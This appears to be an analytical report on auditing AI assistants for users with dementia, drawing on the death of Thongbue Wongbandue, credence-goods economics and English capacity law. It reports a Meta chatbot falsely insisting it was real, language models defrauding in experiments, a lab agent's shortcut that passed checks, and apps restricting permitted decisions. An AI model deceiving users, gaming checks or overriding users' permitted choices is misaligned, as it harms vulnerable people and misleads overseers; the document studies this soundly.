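# Overseeing AI assistants whose users cannot judge what the assistant does

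## Why some users cannot check their AI assistant

An AI assistant is a system that runs on a language model, talks with a person and may also act for that person, for example by sending messages, booking appointments or buying things. Overseeing it means finding out whether it serves its user well, and stepping in when it does not. Users usually do most of this themselves: they notice a wrong booking, complain, and drop products that annoy them. Adults with dementia or another cognitive impairment may be unable to do this, and so may children. Someone else, here called the auditor, then has to judge the assistant's conduct on the user's behalf. This is probably hardest when the user is an adult with dementia who lives at home. Cognitive decline affects consent and agency, care in private homes is often out of sight, and, as *Artificial intelligence in dementia care* (2026) points out, people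 may come to depend on others to interpret what a system produces.

### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef from Piscataway, New Jersey, died on 28 March 2025 after setting out to meet a woman who did not exist. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the events for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using the family's account and the chat transcripts. After a stroke in 2017, Wongbandue never regained the concentration to cook, even at home. By early 2025 he had bouts of confusion and had got lost walking in his own neighbourhood. His wife Linda had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away. Outside his family, he socialised mainly on Facebook, where he began exchanging messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created and ran on Messenger.

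The whole conversation is about a thousand words long. Wongbandue's opening message was the single letter "T", apparently a typo. The chatbot, Billie, sent romantic messages, proposed meeting in person and gave him a New York address with a door code. Wongbandue wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused. He also asked repeatedly whether Billie was real, and the chatbot replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!"

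He still had some judgment. When the chatbot professed its feelings, he suggested waiting until they had met, and he was right to ask whether she was real. But he could not judge whether to trust the answer, because he had asked only the chatbot, whose honesty was in doubt. The screen did show some evidence that she was not real. A notice at the top stated that AI generated the messages, but the first few texts pushed it out of view. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name, and beside the name was a blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic.

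His family saw much less than he did. On the morning of 25 March Linda found him packing for a city where he had not lived in decades, and he brushed off her questions about whom he was visiting. She suspected a scam and feared that someone would rob him. She had their daughter Julie talk to him by phone, distracted him with an errand to the hardware store, and hid his phone. In the early evening their son called the police. The officers told Linda that they could not stop him from leaving, and the most they could do was persuade him to carry a tracking tag in his jacket. He left at 8:45 pm. The family watched the tag travel about two miles, stop by a university parking lot, and reappear outside a hospital emergency room. He had fallen and injured his head and neck.

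Julie and Linda did not go through his phone until the next day. They checked the call history and texts first, then opened Messenger, where Billie's messages were at the top of the inbox. Julie recognised that Billie was an AI, but Linda had to ask what an AI was.

The transcript existed all along, and in principle both Meta and the family could have read it. Meta ran both the chatbot and the messaging service, but it is unknown whether anyone at the company looked, since Meta declined to comment on the death. The family could reach the messages through the phone that Linda hid on the day he left.

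### From reminders to discretion

Unlike Billie, which could only send text, many assistants now also act. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that ordered groceries, reserved restaurant tables and booked flights through a web browser. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a law article that opens with Operator, lists household purchasing, travel and negotiating health insurance among the consumer uses of agents.

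Passi and Singh (2026) write in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published for the research institute Data & Society, that users of AI agents delegate discretion as well as action. A device that sounds at eight o'clock to remind its owner to take a tablet follows a rule somebody fixed in advance, and anyone in the room with a clock and a pill box can tell whether it worked. An assistant told to "sort out my tablets" has to decide which pharmacy to use, whether another brand will do, whether to pay for delivery, and whether to bother the user's daughter about any of it. There is room for drift between the goal the user states, the plan the system forms and the steps it carries out, which Passi and Singh call the goal-plan-execution gap. A reminder device has hardly any such gap, but an assistant can go wrong anywhere in it and still deliver something that looks finished.

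### Principals, agents and credence goods

Economists have studied this kind of delegation for half a century as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal hands a task to an agent who knows more and may have different aims. Kolt describes this imbalance of information both before and after the work is done. Before hiring, an employer knows less about a candidate's abilities than the candidate does. Afterwards, the employer may still be unable to tell whether the employee did the job well, because close monitoring costs too much or the performance measures are misleading.

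The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and Kolt doubts that they carry over to AI agents. A bonus does not motivate a program, and no incentive fixes incompetence at an unfamiliar task, which is often the problem. Monitoring is hard because of the speed and scale at which AI agents work. It was already hard before AI, because people who hire experts for skills they lack cannot judge the experts' work. Better tools for inspecting an AI system may not help much. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that even a principal who could observe the system's internal states could not reliably infer its intent from them.

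Financial incentives still influence the vendor, the company that builds or sells the assistant. Alison Lee, a former Meta researcher whom Horwitz interviewed, believes that economic incentives have led the industry to blur the line between human relationships and engagement with bots.

How badly a buyer fares depends on what the buyer can find out, and when. *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives clothes as an example of a search good, which buyers can inspect before they pay, and wine as an example of an experience good, which buyers can judge only after drinking it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added a third class, credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. Car repair is the standard example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new gearbox.

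In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) restate the problem as having two causes. The seller knows what the buyer needs but the buyer does not, and it is cheaper to get the diagnosis and the repair from the same place. An AI assistant fills both roles when it works out what its user needs and then supplies it.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish undertreatment (a cheap fix when the buyer needed an expensive one), overtreatment (an expensive fix when the buyer needed a cheap one) and overcharging (a cheap fix at the expensive price). They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than doctors and their families were, though this may be because doctors dislike surgery. Chiu and Karni cite a field experiment in Athens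 that is harder to explain away, in which taxi drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the best route on significantly longer detours.

Researchers disagree about whether competition solves this problem. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that sellers will set prices that make honesty pay if customers are alike, each customer in effect stays with whoever made the diagnosis, and either the customer can verify what the seller did or the seller is liable for a fix that falls short. Chiu and Karni let the cost of a second opinion vary between customers, and their model has no equilibrium without fraud. For users with dementia, the more interesting point is that both models assume customers can at least tell whether the problem has gone away. In Chiu and Karni's model, customers refuse to pay if it has not.

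A person with dementia may be unable to tell even whether the assistant has completed a task. Suppose the assistant reports on Monday that it has ordered the tablets, and by Thursday the user no longer remembers asking. An order that never went through then looks the same to the user as one that did. The theory of credence goods assumes that buyers can observe at least this much, so remedies that rely on the buyer's own observation deserve less trust here than the theory gives them.

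Buyers' suspicion helps keep prices down in these markets. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports experiments in which each consumer has a big or a small problem with equal probability, and a solved problem is worth 10. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small one. If nothing constrains the experts, a selfish one always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher of the two posted prices, *p*. A consumer who foresees this expects to gain ½(10 − *p*) − ½*p*, or 5 − *p*. Staying out of the market is worth 1.6 and prices are whole numbers, so this consumer pays at most 3. A consumer who trusted the expert to solve the problem every time would pay up to 8, and at that price would lose 3 on average. Competition among the experts also pushes prices down, but only if consumers compare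 prices.

Erlei found that language models playing the experts consistently set out to defraud, and that when models played both sides, no transaction succeeded without a liability rule. Writing a concern for others into the models' objectives reduced the cheating. Because these were one-shot games with no reputation to protect, they are evidence of what a model may do when its goal is the seller's profit, but much weaker evidence about assistants on sale. Real providers also have an opportunity to cheat, because buyers can hardly verify the quality or quantity of the language-model services they pay for. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) concludes that providers have a significant financial incentive to exploit this.

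### How the ordinary checks fail

Users can complain about a fault only if they notice it. As far as Wongbandue knew, he had nothing to complain about; his daughter, who read the chat, thought Billie told him what he wanted to hear. To switch products, a user has to compare them and then learn a new one, which may be harder for a person with a failing memory than living with the original fault. In Chiu and Karni's model, this person would be a customer with a very high search cost, who tends to accept whatever the first supplier prescribes.

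Ratings look more promising because other people's judgment could stand in for the user's, but their value depends on how well the raters can judge the assistant. Erlei cites a field experiment in which online ratings improved outcomes for consumers, while the chance to diagnose their own problem did not. If the raters share the user's impairment, a high score shows only that they found the assistant pleasant. Ratings may even do harm, because a model that learns from users' approval can come to target the people who are easiest to please.

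The remaining safeguard is the approval prompt. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it assured users that they were always in control because ChatGPT asks permission before taking consequential actions. Passi and Singh object that a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. They think builders favour such controls partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent did. For a user with dementia, the prompt could be worse than having none, because a "yes" from someone who did not understand the question is still recorded as consent and shifts some of the blame to them.

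### Seeing, understanding and remembering

"Cannot check" covers at least three different troubles, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes the user cannot see what the assistant does. For example, the assistant may write to the pharmacy without showing anything about it on the screen. The notice that scrolled out of Wongbandue's view is a minor case of the same problem. A healthy user would be just as unable to see these things, and the remedy is to keep a record where somebody can find it.

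Sometimes a user can see everything and still not understand it. The label "AI" appeared under Billie's name, but Linda Wongbandue, a former nurse with no reported impairment, did not know what an AI was either. More records do not help a person in this position. Checking even a single purchase takes several judgments. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) counts a recommendation as good if the product has everything the user insists on, the facts given about it are correct, and the choice strikes a reasonable balance between the user's other wishes. It defines 19 ways to fail. A model may correctly record that a family needs six seats and then choose a car with five. Most parents would notice the mistake, but a user who has lost track of the requirement needs an explanation simple enough to follow, or a person to interpret the recommendation. That person will need to know what the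 user originally wanted, which may not be written down anywhere.

Some users see and understand what the assistant does at the time but cannot remember or report it later. A woman might realize at ten in the morning that her assistant has bought a second kettle, and be cross about it, but have nothing to tell her son at six. She would forget even a very clear explanation by then, so it would help to have a way to collect her reaction while she has it. It is hard to say whether Wongbandue belongs in this group. He would not tell his wife whom he was visiting, and he may have forgotten the details or may have wanted to keep them to himself.

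One person can have all of these difficulties, in proportions that change from hour to hour. Legal capacity is similarly assessed for a particular decision at a particular time.

### How well anyone can check

People with no impairment can also struggle to check an AI agent's work. Passi and Singh did fieldwork with a team in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on routine research tasks. One task used video data on fruit flies exposed to a small light. The agent was supposed to work out each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, and then average across the flies. Instead it used one heavily labelled fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the true mean, so the figures fell within the permitted tolerance. The scientists were specialists who had designed the task and set the standard themselves, yet they at first believed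 that the agent had succeeded. They found the shortcut only when they retraced its steps.

Users need more than the full record to check an assistant's work. Passi and Singh describe a run of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a quiz question about which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words. Asking a system to account for itself, as Wongbandue did, is a poor substitute for reading the log, because such accounts can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

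According to Passi and Singh, a person can intervene in time only if they know enough about what the system can do, observe enough of what it is doing, and have enough control over it. Greater reliability can make oversight harder, because people stop watching an agent that is nearly always right. Fieldwork around one laboratory is thin evidence for claims about households, but the laboratory should be the favourable case, since it has experts, explicit criteria and people whose job is to look. If they nearly missed the fly, their ability to check an assistant differs from that of a man with dementia only in degree. The difference is very large for memory, since the biologists could return to the trace a week later and pick up where they had left off. It is smaller for seeing and understanding, and good health alone will not make a relative who takes over the checking good at it.

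### Who could check instead

The obvious candidates for auditor are family members, clinicians, the vendor and regulators, and they have three main methods. A log is a stored record, made as events happen, of what the assistant was told, said and did. Remote monitoring is continuous observation from a distance, with an alert when something looks wrong. Inspection is a periodic examination by an outside body that has a published standard and the power to demand evidence. Whatever the method, an auditor needs access to the evidence, the competence to tell good conduct from bad, independence, enough time to do the work, and the authority to stop the assistant or undo what it did. Independence matters because an auditor who gains from the assistant's success has a reason to pass it. The auditor also needs to report a finding before the harm occurs. People who have the responsibility without the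 authority become what Passi and Singh, borrowing a phrase, call "moral crumple zones", better placed to take the blame for harm than to prevent it.

On 25 March 2025 nobody around Wongbandue passed all five tests. Linda was independent of Meta and had most of a day. She also had access in a loose sense, because the evidence was in a phone she had hidden, but she did not know to look for a chatbot, and if she had opened Messenger that morning she might well have taken Billie for a woman. She had no authority over him once he left the house. The clinicians were still waiting to see him. Meta could read the messages, knew what Billie was and could have switched it off, but it was judging its own product. Its internal standards, which Horwitz examined, did not restrict bots from telling users they were real people or proposing to meet them, so a reviewer following the standards faithfully would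 have found no grounds in them to stop the invitation. As for regulators, by that August New York and Maine had passed laws requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not people, but Wongbandue lived in New Jersey, and his conversation had opened with such a notice anyway.

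## Finding out what a particular user can still judge

Before anyone sets up logs or alerts, someone has to find out which decisions the user can still make and which of the assistant's mistakes the user would still catch. Otherwise the auditor may do needless harm by taking over decisions the user could have made, or fail to help with the ones the user can't. Knowing whether the user has a dementia diagnosis is not enough to tell which decisions those are. Wongbandue had not been diagnosed with dementia when he set out for New York, and many people who have been can still say what they want for dinner and whom they trust to order it.

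The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, treats capacity as the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Under the Act, a person's age, appearance or medical condition alone cannot establish that they lack capacity. Gloucestershire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Simple guides Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives the example of someone who cannot decide a complex financial question but can choose what to buy at the local shop.

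### The legal test

The assessor must assume that the person has capacity unless the evidence makes incapacity more likely than not. Section 1 of the Act also requires the assessor to take all practicable steps to help the person decide. According to the official commentary on the Act, these steps could include finding a setting where the person is comfortable or bringing in an expert to help them express their views. An unwise choice does not by itself show incapacity.

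The UK Supreme Court set out the order of the remaining steps in *A Local Authority v JB* (2021). The assessor first names the decision, then identifies the information relevant to it, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or not deciding. The assessor then asks whether the person can understand that information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. Under section 3 of the Act, a person who cannot do any one of these is unable to make the decision. Only then does the assessor ask whether an impairment of the mind or brain is the cause. Mental Health Law Online's *ICLR (2025) WLR(D) 96* (2025) records a successful appeal in which one complaint was that the judge had started with the person's impairments and reasoned from them to incapacity.

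The test of capacity makes some allowance for people with failing memories. The information can be explained in simple language or pictures, and the person needs to retain it for only a short time. The woman who is cross about a second kettle at ten in the morning may therefore have full capacity to decide against it, even if she has forgotten about it by six that evening. But she cannot check later that the assistant respected her decision, so an assessment of capacity gives an auditor only part of what they need to know.

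The Act's Code of Practice treats a person's understanding as more important when a decision could have serious or grave consequences. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated* calls the 2007 Code out of date in significant ways, but the Supreme Court relied on this passage in *JB*. The court also said that assessors should not demand more foresight or finer analysis than people without an impairment bring to the same decision.

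The nearest precedent for an AI assistant may be a pair of 2019 cases about internet use, which Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, social media and the internet* summarises. The judge, Cobb, treated going online as a separate decision, because treating it as part of "care" or "contact" might take away too much freedom. He listed what a person needs to understand, including that people met online may not be who they say they are and may exploit them financially. He left out the risk that internet use is addictive or psychologically harmful, since many capable users never think about it. By the same reasoning, nobody should fail a test about using an assistant because they cannot explain a language model. They should, however, know to ask whether the woman sending them messages exists, as Wongbandue did.

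### Three requests to an assistant

Suppose a user asks the assistant to move a reminder from eight o'clock to nine. The relevant information is what the reminder is for, when it will now sound, and whether the extra hour matters. If the reminder is for a television programme, almost anyone who can make the request can make the decision. If it is for a tablet that must be taken with breakfast, the user also needs to understand this, probably after a one-sentence explanation. Forgetting the change by lunchtime would not make the user fail the legal test.

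Payments that look alike on a screen can involve different decisions. To send £40 to a grandson, the user should know roughly how much it is, who will get it and that it may not come back. To send £4,000 to a friend they have only met online, they also need to understand that the friend may be lying and weigh that when deciding. Whether they can weigh it is hard to assess. A man might repeat the warning accurately and send the money anyway because he is lonely and thinks the risk worth taking, which is an unwise choice but his to make. Another might repeat it just as accurately but be unable to apply it to the person who wrote to him this morning. Asking what would change his mind may help to distinguish the two cases. Professionals can also consult new guidance on assessing financial capacity, which the Association of Lifetime Lawyers published in June, according to the July issue of 39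 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026).

A user may tell the assistant not to let her daughter see the hospital's letters. In a similar case, *London Borough of Camden v BW & Anor*, Lieven (2026) upheld a finding that BW, a young autistic woman, could not decide whether her sister should receive information about her care. An expert witness had concluded that she could, but he had not explored with BW what would follow if her sister, who had been vital in getting her the support she needed, could no longer speak up for her. 39 Essex Chambers comments that assessors can conclude too readily that a person has capacity when they want to uphold confidentiality and do not probe whether the person recognises their own support network.

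The case does not mean that relatives are entitled to the letters. Both judges relied on the fact that BW already lacked capacity to make decisions about her care. A user may keep the letters to herself if she still manages her own appointments and knows that her daughter won't be able to help with anything she isn't shown.

### What users with cognitive impairment report

Some existing systems restrict their users without any assessment of this kind. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 45 people aged 60 or over with clinically diagnosed cognitive impairment (22 mild, 12 moderate and 11 severe). The researchers interviewed 31 of them directly, for 35 to 55 minutes each, and relied on caregivers for the other 14. About half the participants had used assistants that answer medical questions, 28 had used health-management apps, 15 had used conversational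 memory-training tools, and 12 had used companion chatbots. These products mostly talk, remind and pass on data, so the findings apply less directly to assistants that buy things.

From the interviews, Meng and colleagues derived five mechanisms by which the systems shape what a user can do:

- **AI capability constraint** limits what the system will say. One man asked whether his dizziness was serious, and the system listed possibilities and told him to contact a doctor.
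- **Human oversight embedding** brings another person into the decision, for example by telling the user to show an answer to his daughter before acting on it.
- **Cognitive engagement maintenance** makes the user do some of the thinking. A man who had mislaid his medicine got a question about whether he had opened a certain drawer yesterday, and gradually remembered.
- **Human–AI relationship regulation** interrupts long chats and suggests doing something else.
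- **Risk transparency and control** covers warnings, recording notices and permission settings, which a relative often manages.

Only the prompts to think and remember directly support the user's own judgment. The other four mechanisms reduce risk by limiting the system or handing control to somebody else. When an app asked P11, a 60-year-old man with mild impairment, whether to change the time of a reminder, it required a second person's face scan, and he could not make the change. "I thought I could just press it myself," he told the interviewers. Meng and colleagues point out that the requirement let the activity continue in conditions the system treated as potentially unsafe. But changing a reminder is about the smallest decision an assistant handles, and the Act's approach would have been to presume that P11 could make it until someone showed otherwise.

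Almost all the participants with mild impairment, and many with moderate impairment, described such tensions. One man said he was an adult and should have his own dignity. Another only wanted a general idea about a health question, but the system kept sending him to a doctor. P11 found the supportive mechanism's step-by-step questions exhausting when he was already tired. A woman whose apps combined several protections said tasks she could once finish alone now involved many steps and other people.

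Complaints almost disappeared among people with severe impairment, and Meng and colleagues conclude that protective mechanisms can give these users necessary safeguards but restrict those with milder impairment. The evidence about milder impairment is much stronger, because all 22 people in that group spoke for themselves. None of the 11 people with severe impairment did, so the evidence about them comes from relatives and doctors, who tended to value control over risk. One relative said, "She just does whatever she's told," which might describe contentment or an inability to object. Meng and colleagues used caregivers' accounts only as evidence of observable behaviour, and they warn that a design may appear to work because its users can no longer express dissatisfaction.

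The study has other limits. Participants were recalling past use, some of them with impaired memories, and each gave one interview, so the study cannot show how anyone's views changed as their condition progressed. They were recruited through health centres and hospitals in particular places, and doctors screened for people able to communicate. The mix of caregivers is also slightly uncertain, since the text gives seven doctors and seven relatives while the accompanying table lists six and eight. These limits do little to weaken the complaints of people with mild impairment, who were describing their own frustration. But they do mean that a lack of complaints from a user with severe impairment is weak evidence that the assistant is good.

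### A procedure for one household

Meng and colleagues want systems to adjust their protections to the user, perhaps by tracking response times and signs of confusion. The assistant would then decide how closely others should watch it, so someone independent of the vendor should at least check the result. For everyday decisions, this person need not be a professional. Mind's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that friends and family can assess capacity for straightforward day-to-day actions, while harder decisions may need a health professional. The following procedure is a proposal that builds on the legal test and has not been validated.

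The assessment begins with a list of everything the assistant can do, taken from its settings and from a week or two of its activity. Grouping these actions by kind and by the size of the possible loss seems a reasonable compromise between testing every action separately and giving a single verdict on "using the assistant", which would be far too coarse. For example, small purchases from a familiar shop could go in one group and transfers to new people in another. The Supreme Court accepted in *JB* that assessing a person's capacity afresh for each possible sexual partner would be impracticable and intrusive, and the same is surely true of assessing it for each grocery order. The groups can later help to decide which actions need someone's approval.

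The user then hears a plain explanation of each group, at a time of day that suits them, and explains it back in their own words. Good questions are concrete, such as "What will happen if you say yes?", "Who will see this?" and "Can you get the money back?" The Camden case shows that the assessor must ask about the consequence that matters most, even if the user never mentions it. A user who struggles to put things into words can point or choose between pictures.

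Explaining back can miss a problem that Community Care Inform points out: some people can understand information, retain it and communicate a decision, yet be unable to use or weigh it. One of Meng and colleagues' interviews may illustrate the opposite problem. A woman saw a warning that she should leave an issue to her family and stopped, although she did not fully understand it, so anyone watching would have thought the warning had worked. The assessor should therefore look at what users do as well as what they say, and ask them why they did it.

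One way to test what a user can still judge is to plant a harmless error. The assistant might show a shopping list with six bottles of bleach, or draft a message to the wrong niece, with both the order and the message blocked from being sent. The assessor watches whether the user notices, then explains what happened. Because this is a small deception, the user should agree beforehand to occasional tests. The assessor should also try the same error on a relative with no impairment. If both miss it, the error was hard to spot, like the agent's fruit fly shortcut that the biologists nearly missed.

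A missed error does not prove incapacity, because the Act's test is about making decisions, and noticing other people's mistakes is a different skill. But it is a reason to have someone else check that group of actions. Success is also easy to overrate. A user who catches only 55 per cent of errors would still catch five in a row about one time in twenty, and a user who catches 74 per cent would catch ten in a row about as often. Planting ten errors at one a week would take more than two months, and the user's abilities may change in that time. Catching a wrong grocery order is also weak evidence that the user would catch a false payee.

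Meng and colleagues recommend measuring how well users comprehend an AI system's output and how often they contest or revise its suggestions, but they did not plant errors. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) offers no established questionnaire and leaves measures of older adults' autonomy when using agents to future work.

Finally, the assessor repeats the exercise. The Act's test sets no timetable, but capacity is judged at a particular time, so one afternoon's result cannot stand indefinitely. It makes sense to repeat the exercise after a hospital stay, a change of medication, or an update that lets the assistant do something new. If the user is sharper in the mornings, the assessor should test in both mornings and evenings and record the hour. But frequent testing, such as monthly questions about bleach, could make users feel treated "like someone who is about to die",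 which P11 did not want.

### Choosing an auditor in advance

Some of the difficulty goes away if users choose their auditor while they still can. A woman with early dementia might name her niece, agree that the niece may read the purchase log but not private chats, and say when this should start. She has to understand what the niece will see and what might follow, but not every transaction the niece will later check. Because capacity is specific to the decision, she may well be able to choose someone she trusts even after she can no longer judge a payment.

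Naming the niece has a modest legal effect. Under section 4 of the Act, anyone who later makes a decision in the woman's best interests must consider what she wrote while she had capacity and, where it is practicable and appropriate to consult them, the views of people she named. This does not give the niece power to switch the assistant off. To make her a proxy with authority to decide, the woman would need to grant her a lasting power of attorney. Such arrangements matter partly because relatives do not always guess a person's wishes correctly.

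But wishes change. Five years later, the woman may resent her niece reading about her shopping and want it to stop. If she still has capacity to make that decision, it stops. If she does not, the Act requires considering both her past and present wishes, but it has no rule for which prevails. Her earlier choice was better informed about the assistant's risks, but she made it without knowing what living under observation would be like.

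A person can also become more willing to accept protection. One man with moderate impairment told Meng and colleagues that the limited information he now received would once have made him quite angry but was now just right for him. If he had made a binding choice in advance, he might have refused protection that he later welcomed.

English law has recently given more weight to a person's present feelings when deciding whether care arrangements deprive them of liberty. In 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Cheshire West*, its 2014 decision on that question. The June issue of 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) explains that a person who lacks capacity to decide on their living arrangements can now consent to confinement, for human-rights purposes, by showing contentment with it. This is only an analogy, because the judgment leaves consent under the Mental Capacity Act unchanged.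 But the court also gave acquiescence less weight where sedatives might suppress objections, and an assistant that chats with its user all day could have a similar, milder effect.

It therefore seems wise to treat advance consent as a starting point and keep asking the user. *Midlothian Council v DM*, a case in 39 Essex Chambers' July issue, offers a model from a much more serious setting. Every four to six weeks, an independent advocate meets a man confined in a care placement and asks whether he is content and whether he wants to challenge his guardian's powers. If he does, the council pays for a solicitor even when it disagrees with him. With a personal assistant, a friend other than the niece could ask the user a few times a year, and a clear objection could suspend the niece's access to everything except large payments until someone has looked into the objection.

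### The dignity of risk

A household could avoid all this effort by locking the assistant down. The argument against doing so is called "dignity of risk". Meng and colleagues draw on Tanis and Lewis, who argue that people with cognitive disabilities should keep the chance to make choices and accept reasonable risks rather than be shielded from all risk. Other adults are allowed to waste money and trust unsuitable people without first proving their competence. An impairment may weaken someone's judgment in some matters, but the other decisions in their life are still theirs to make. The Act similarly tolerates unwise decisions and requires consideration of less restrictive ways to achieve the same purpose.

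The usual reply is that taking a risk has dignity only if the person knows they are taking it. Wongbandue believed he was going to visit a woman in New York, when he was going to an address a chatbot had given him, so stopping him would not have been an insult. This seems right, but it justifies less restriction than people sometimes claim. If the problem is a false belief, the first remedy is to correct it in terms the user can follow. Blocking the action becomes easier to defend when that fails and the loss would be serious or permanent. A user who wants to spend £15 on a third umbrella should probably be allowed to. Accepting the risk of a bad purchase also doesn't mean accepting the risk of a badly made assistant, so vendors cannot defend one by appealing to the dignity of risk.

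Watching restricts people less than blocking does, because the user still makes the choice and someone else sees it afterwards. But people who know they are being watched can hold back. A man with mild impairment whom Meng and colleagues interviewed knew that his app was recording him, and said, "I don't dare to say everything."

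## Family members and clinicians as auditors

When a user can no longer check an assistant, a relative usually takes over. AARP, the American association for older people, reported in 2025 that 74 per cent of people caring for someone aged 50 or over live with that person or within 20 minutes of them, so distance is seldom the obstacle. Linda Wongbandue, for example, was in the same house as the phone. But to judge a message or a purchase, a relative has to know what the user would have wanted, and relatives know this less well than they think.

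### How well relatives know the user's wishes

Most of the evidence concerns medical treatment near the end of life. Researchers describe a situation to a patient, such as a coma after a stroke, and ask which treatments the patient would accept. They then ask the patient's surrogate, the person who would decide for them, to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) pooled 16 such studies, with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, and found that surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes. So the woman with early dementia who names her niece as auditor gets someone she trusts, which is worth having, but the niece may not be able to predict what her aunt would want.

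Later studies have changed the average little. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 articles and found a median agreement of 71 per cent, with half the results between 64 and 75 per cent. The lowest and highest results both come from one experiment with only 14 pairs, in which 100 per cent of surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with 33 per cent of those who heard a verbal description. A study with 60 pairs found an average of 39 per cent.

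The studies in this review have mixed results on whether talking with patients helps surrogates predict their wishes. In one with 300 pairs, surrogates who had heard about the patient's wishes in detail had nearly twice the odds of predicting correctly. In a survey of 2,750 pairs, discussion made surrogates less uncertain but did not make them wrong less often. Detail may be what matters, since surrogates in a third study did better after listening to the patient talk through their values with a researcher. If so, a niece would learn more by asking whether her aunt would mind the assistant switching to a cheaper tea than by asking what she wants from it in general.

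A surrogate's confidence is a poor guide to whether they need to discuss the patient's wishes. Medical Xpress' *Health surrogates for older adults often don't know their care preferences* (2018) describes a study of 349 patients, led by Terri Fried of Yale, in which 75 per cent of surrogates felt extremely confident but only 21 per cent knew what the patient would want. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) found a milder mismatch among 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over. More than 80 per cent thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. When asked how important 11 things would be to their partner at the end of life, participants gave the partner's exact answer for 5.1 of them on average, though they could tell important from unimportant for 8.6. Confidence was still of some use, because participants who felt surer were more accurate.

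One of the Swiss questions suggests how little intimacy can add. Nearly 95 per cent of respondents would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely to regain capacity. A stranger who gave that answer for everybody would have been right about 95 per cent of the time, whereas partners scored no more than 81 per cent on any question. (Some of the shortfall may come from people who honestly answered "don't know".)

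An auditor of an assistant mostly needs to know what the user would want in smaller matters, where the older research is less help. More than 90 per cent of the scenarios that Shalowitz and colleagues pooled involved treatment to save or sustain life, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* The closest evidence on daily life comes from *Do Family Proxies Get It Right?* (2017), in which Heid and colleagues asked 85 nursing home residents and their relatives to rate the importance of 72 everyday preferences. The two groups' average ratings differed clearly on only 12, but individual pairs seldom gave exactly the same rating. Pairs agreed more often when the researchers reduced the answers to "important" or "not important". Similarly, one study in Clayton and colleagues' review found that relatives of people with cognitive impairment could generally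 tell which values mattered to the person, but underestimated the importance of 16 of the 24 values.

A son probably knows that his mother cares about money. He is less likely to know how much a second kettle would annoy her, or whether she would rather waste £25 than have him go through her orders. His view of her life may also differ more from hers as the dementia advances. *Enhancing HRQoL assessment for economic evaluation in dementia populations* compared how people with dementia and their family carers rated the person's quality of life, and their answers matched less closely when the dementia was more severe. It is then hard to know whose answers to trust, because the person's own may have become less reliable too.

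Some ethicists would rather have a machine predict what a patient would have wanted. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends the idea partly because human surrogates are often inaccurate and find the task very stressful. The proposed tool is a language model fine-tuned on what the patient has written over the years. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies that if those writings reveal the preference, people can read them directly, with more context than the model preserves. If they do not, the model will produce a plausible answer that at best reflects what people like the patient want. The objection seems even stronger for an audit, because an assistant that predicted what its user would have wanted would supply the standard for judging its own conduct. A relative auditing the assistant would do better to look for what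 the user wrote on the subject in old messages.

### Time and attention

Even a relative who knows the user well needs time to check what the assistant does. The Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* (2026) reports that 12.7 million unpaid carers of people with dementia in the United States provide an average of nearly 30 hours of care a week, and that 59 per cent rate the emotional stress as high or very high. In a 2014 poll by the same organisation, 41 per cent said nobody else was giving unpaid help. One study found that care rose from 151 hours a month at the outset of dementia to 283 hours eight years later, so carers have less time to check the assistant as users become less able to notice its faults.

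How long an audit takes depends on how much the user talks. Linda could have read her husband's whole conversation with Billie in four minutes. Someone who chats aloud with an assistant for an hour a day might produce 60,000 words a week, most of them small talk. Reading those at 250 words a minute would take four hours, and a carer who already provides 30 hours of care a week is unlikely to find another four.

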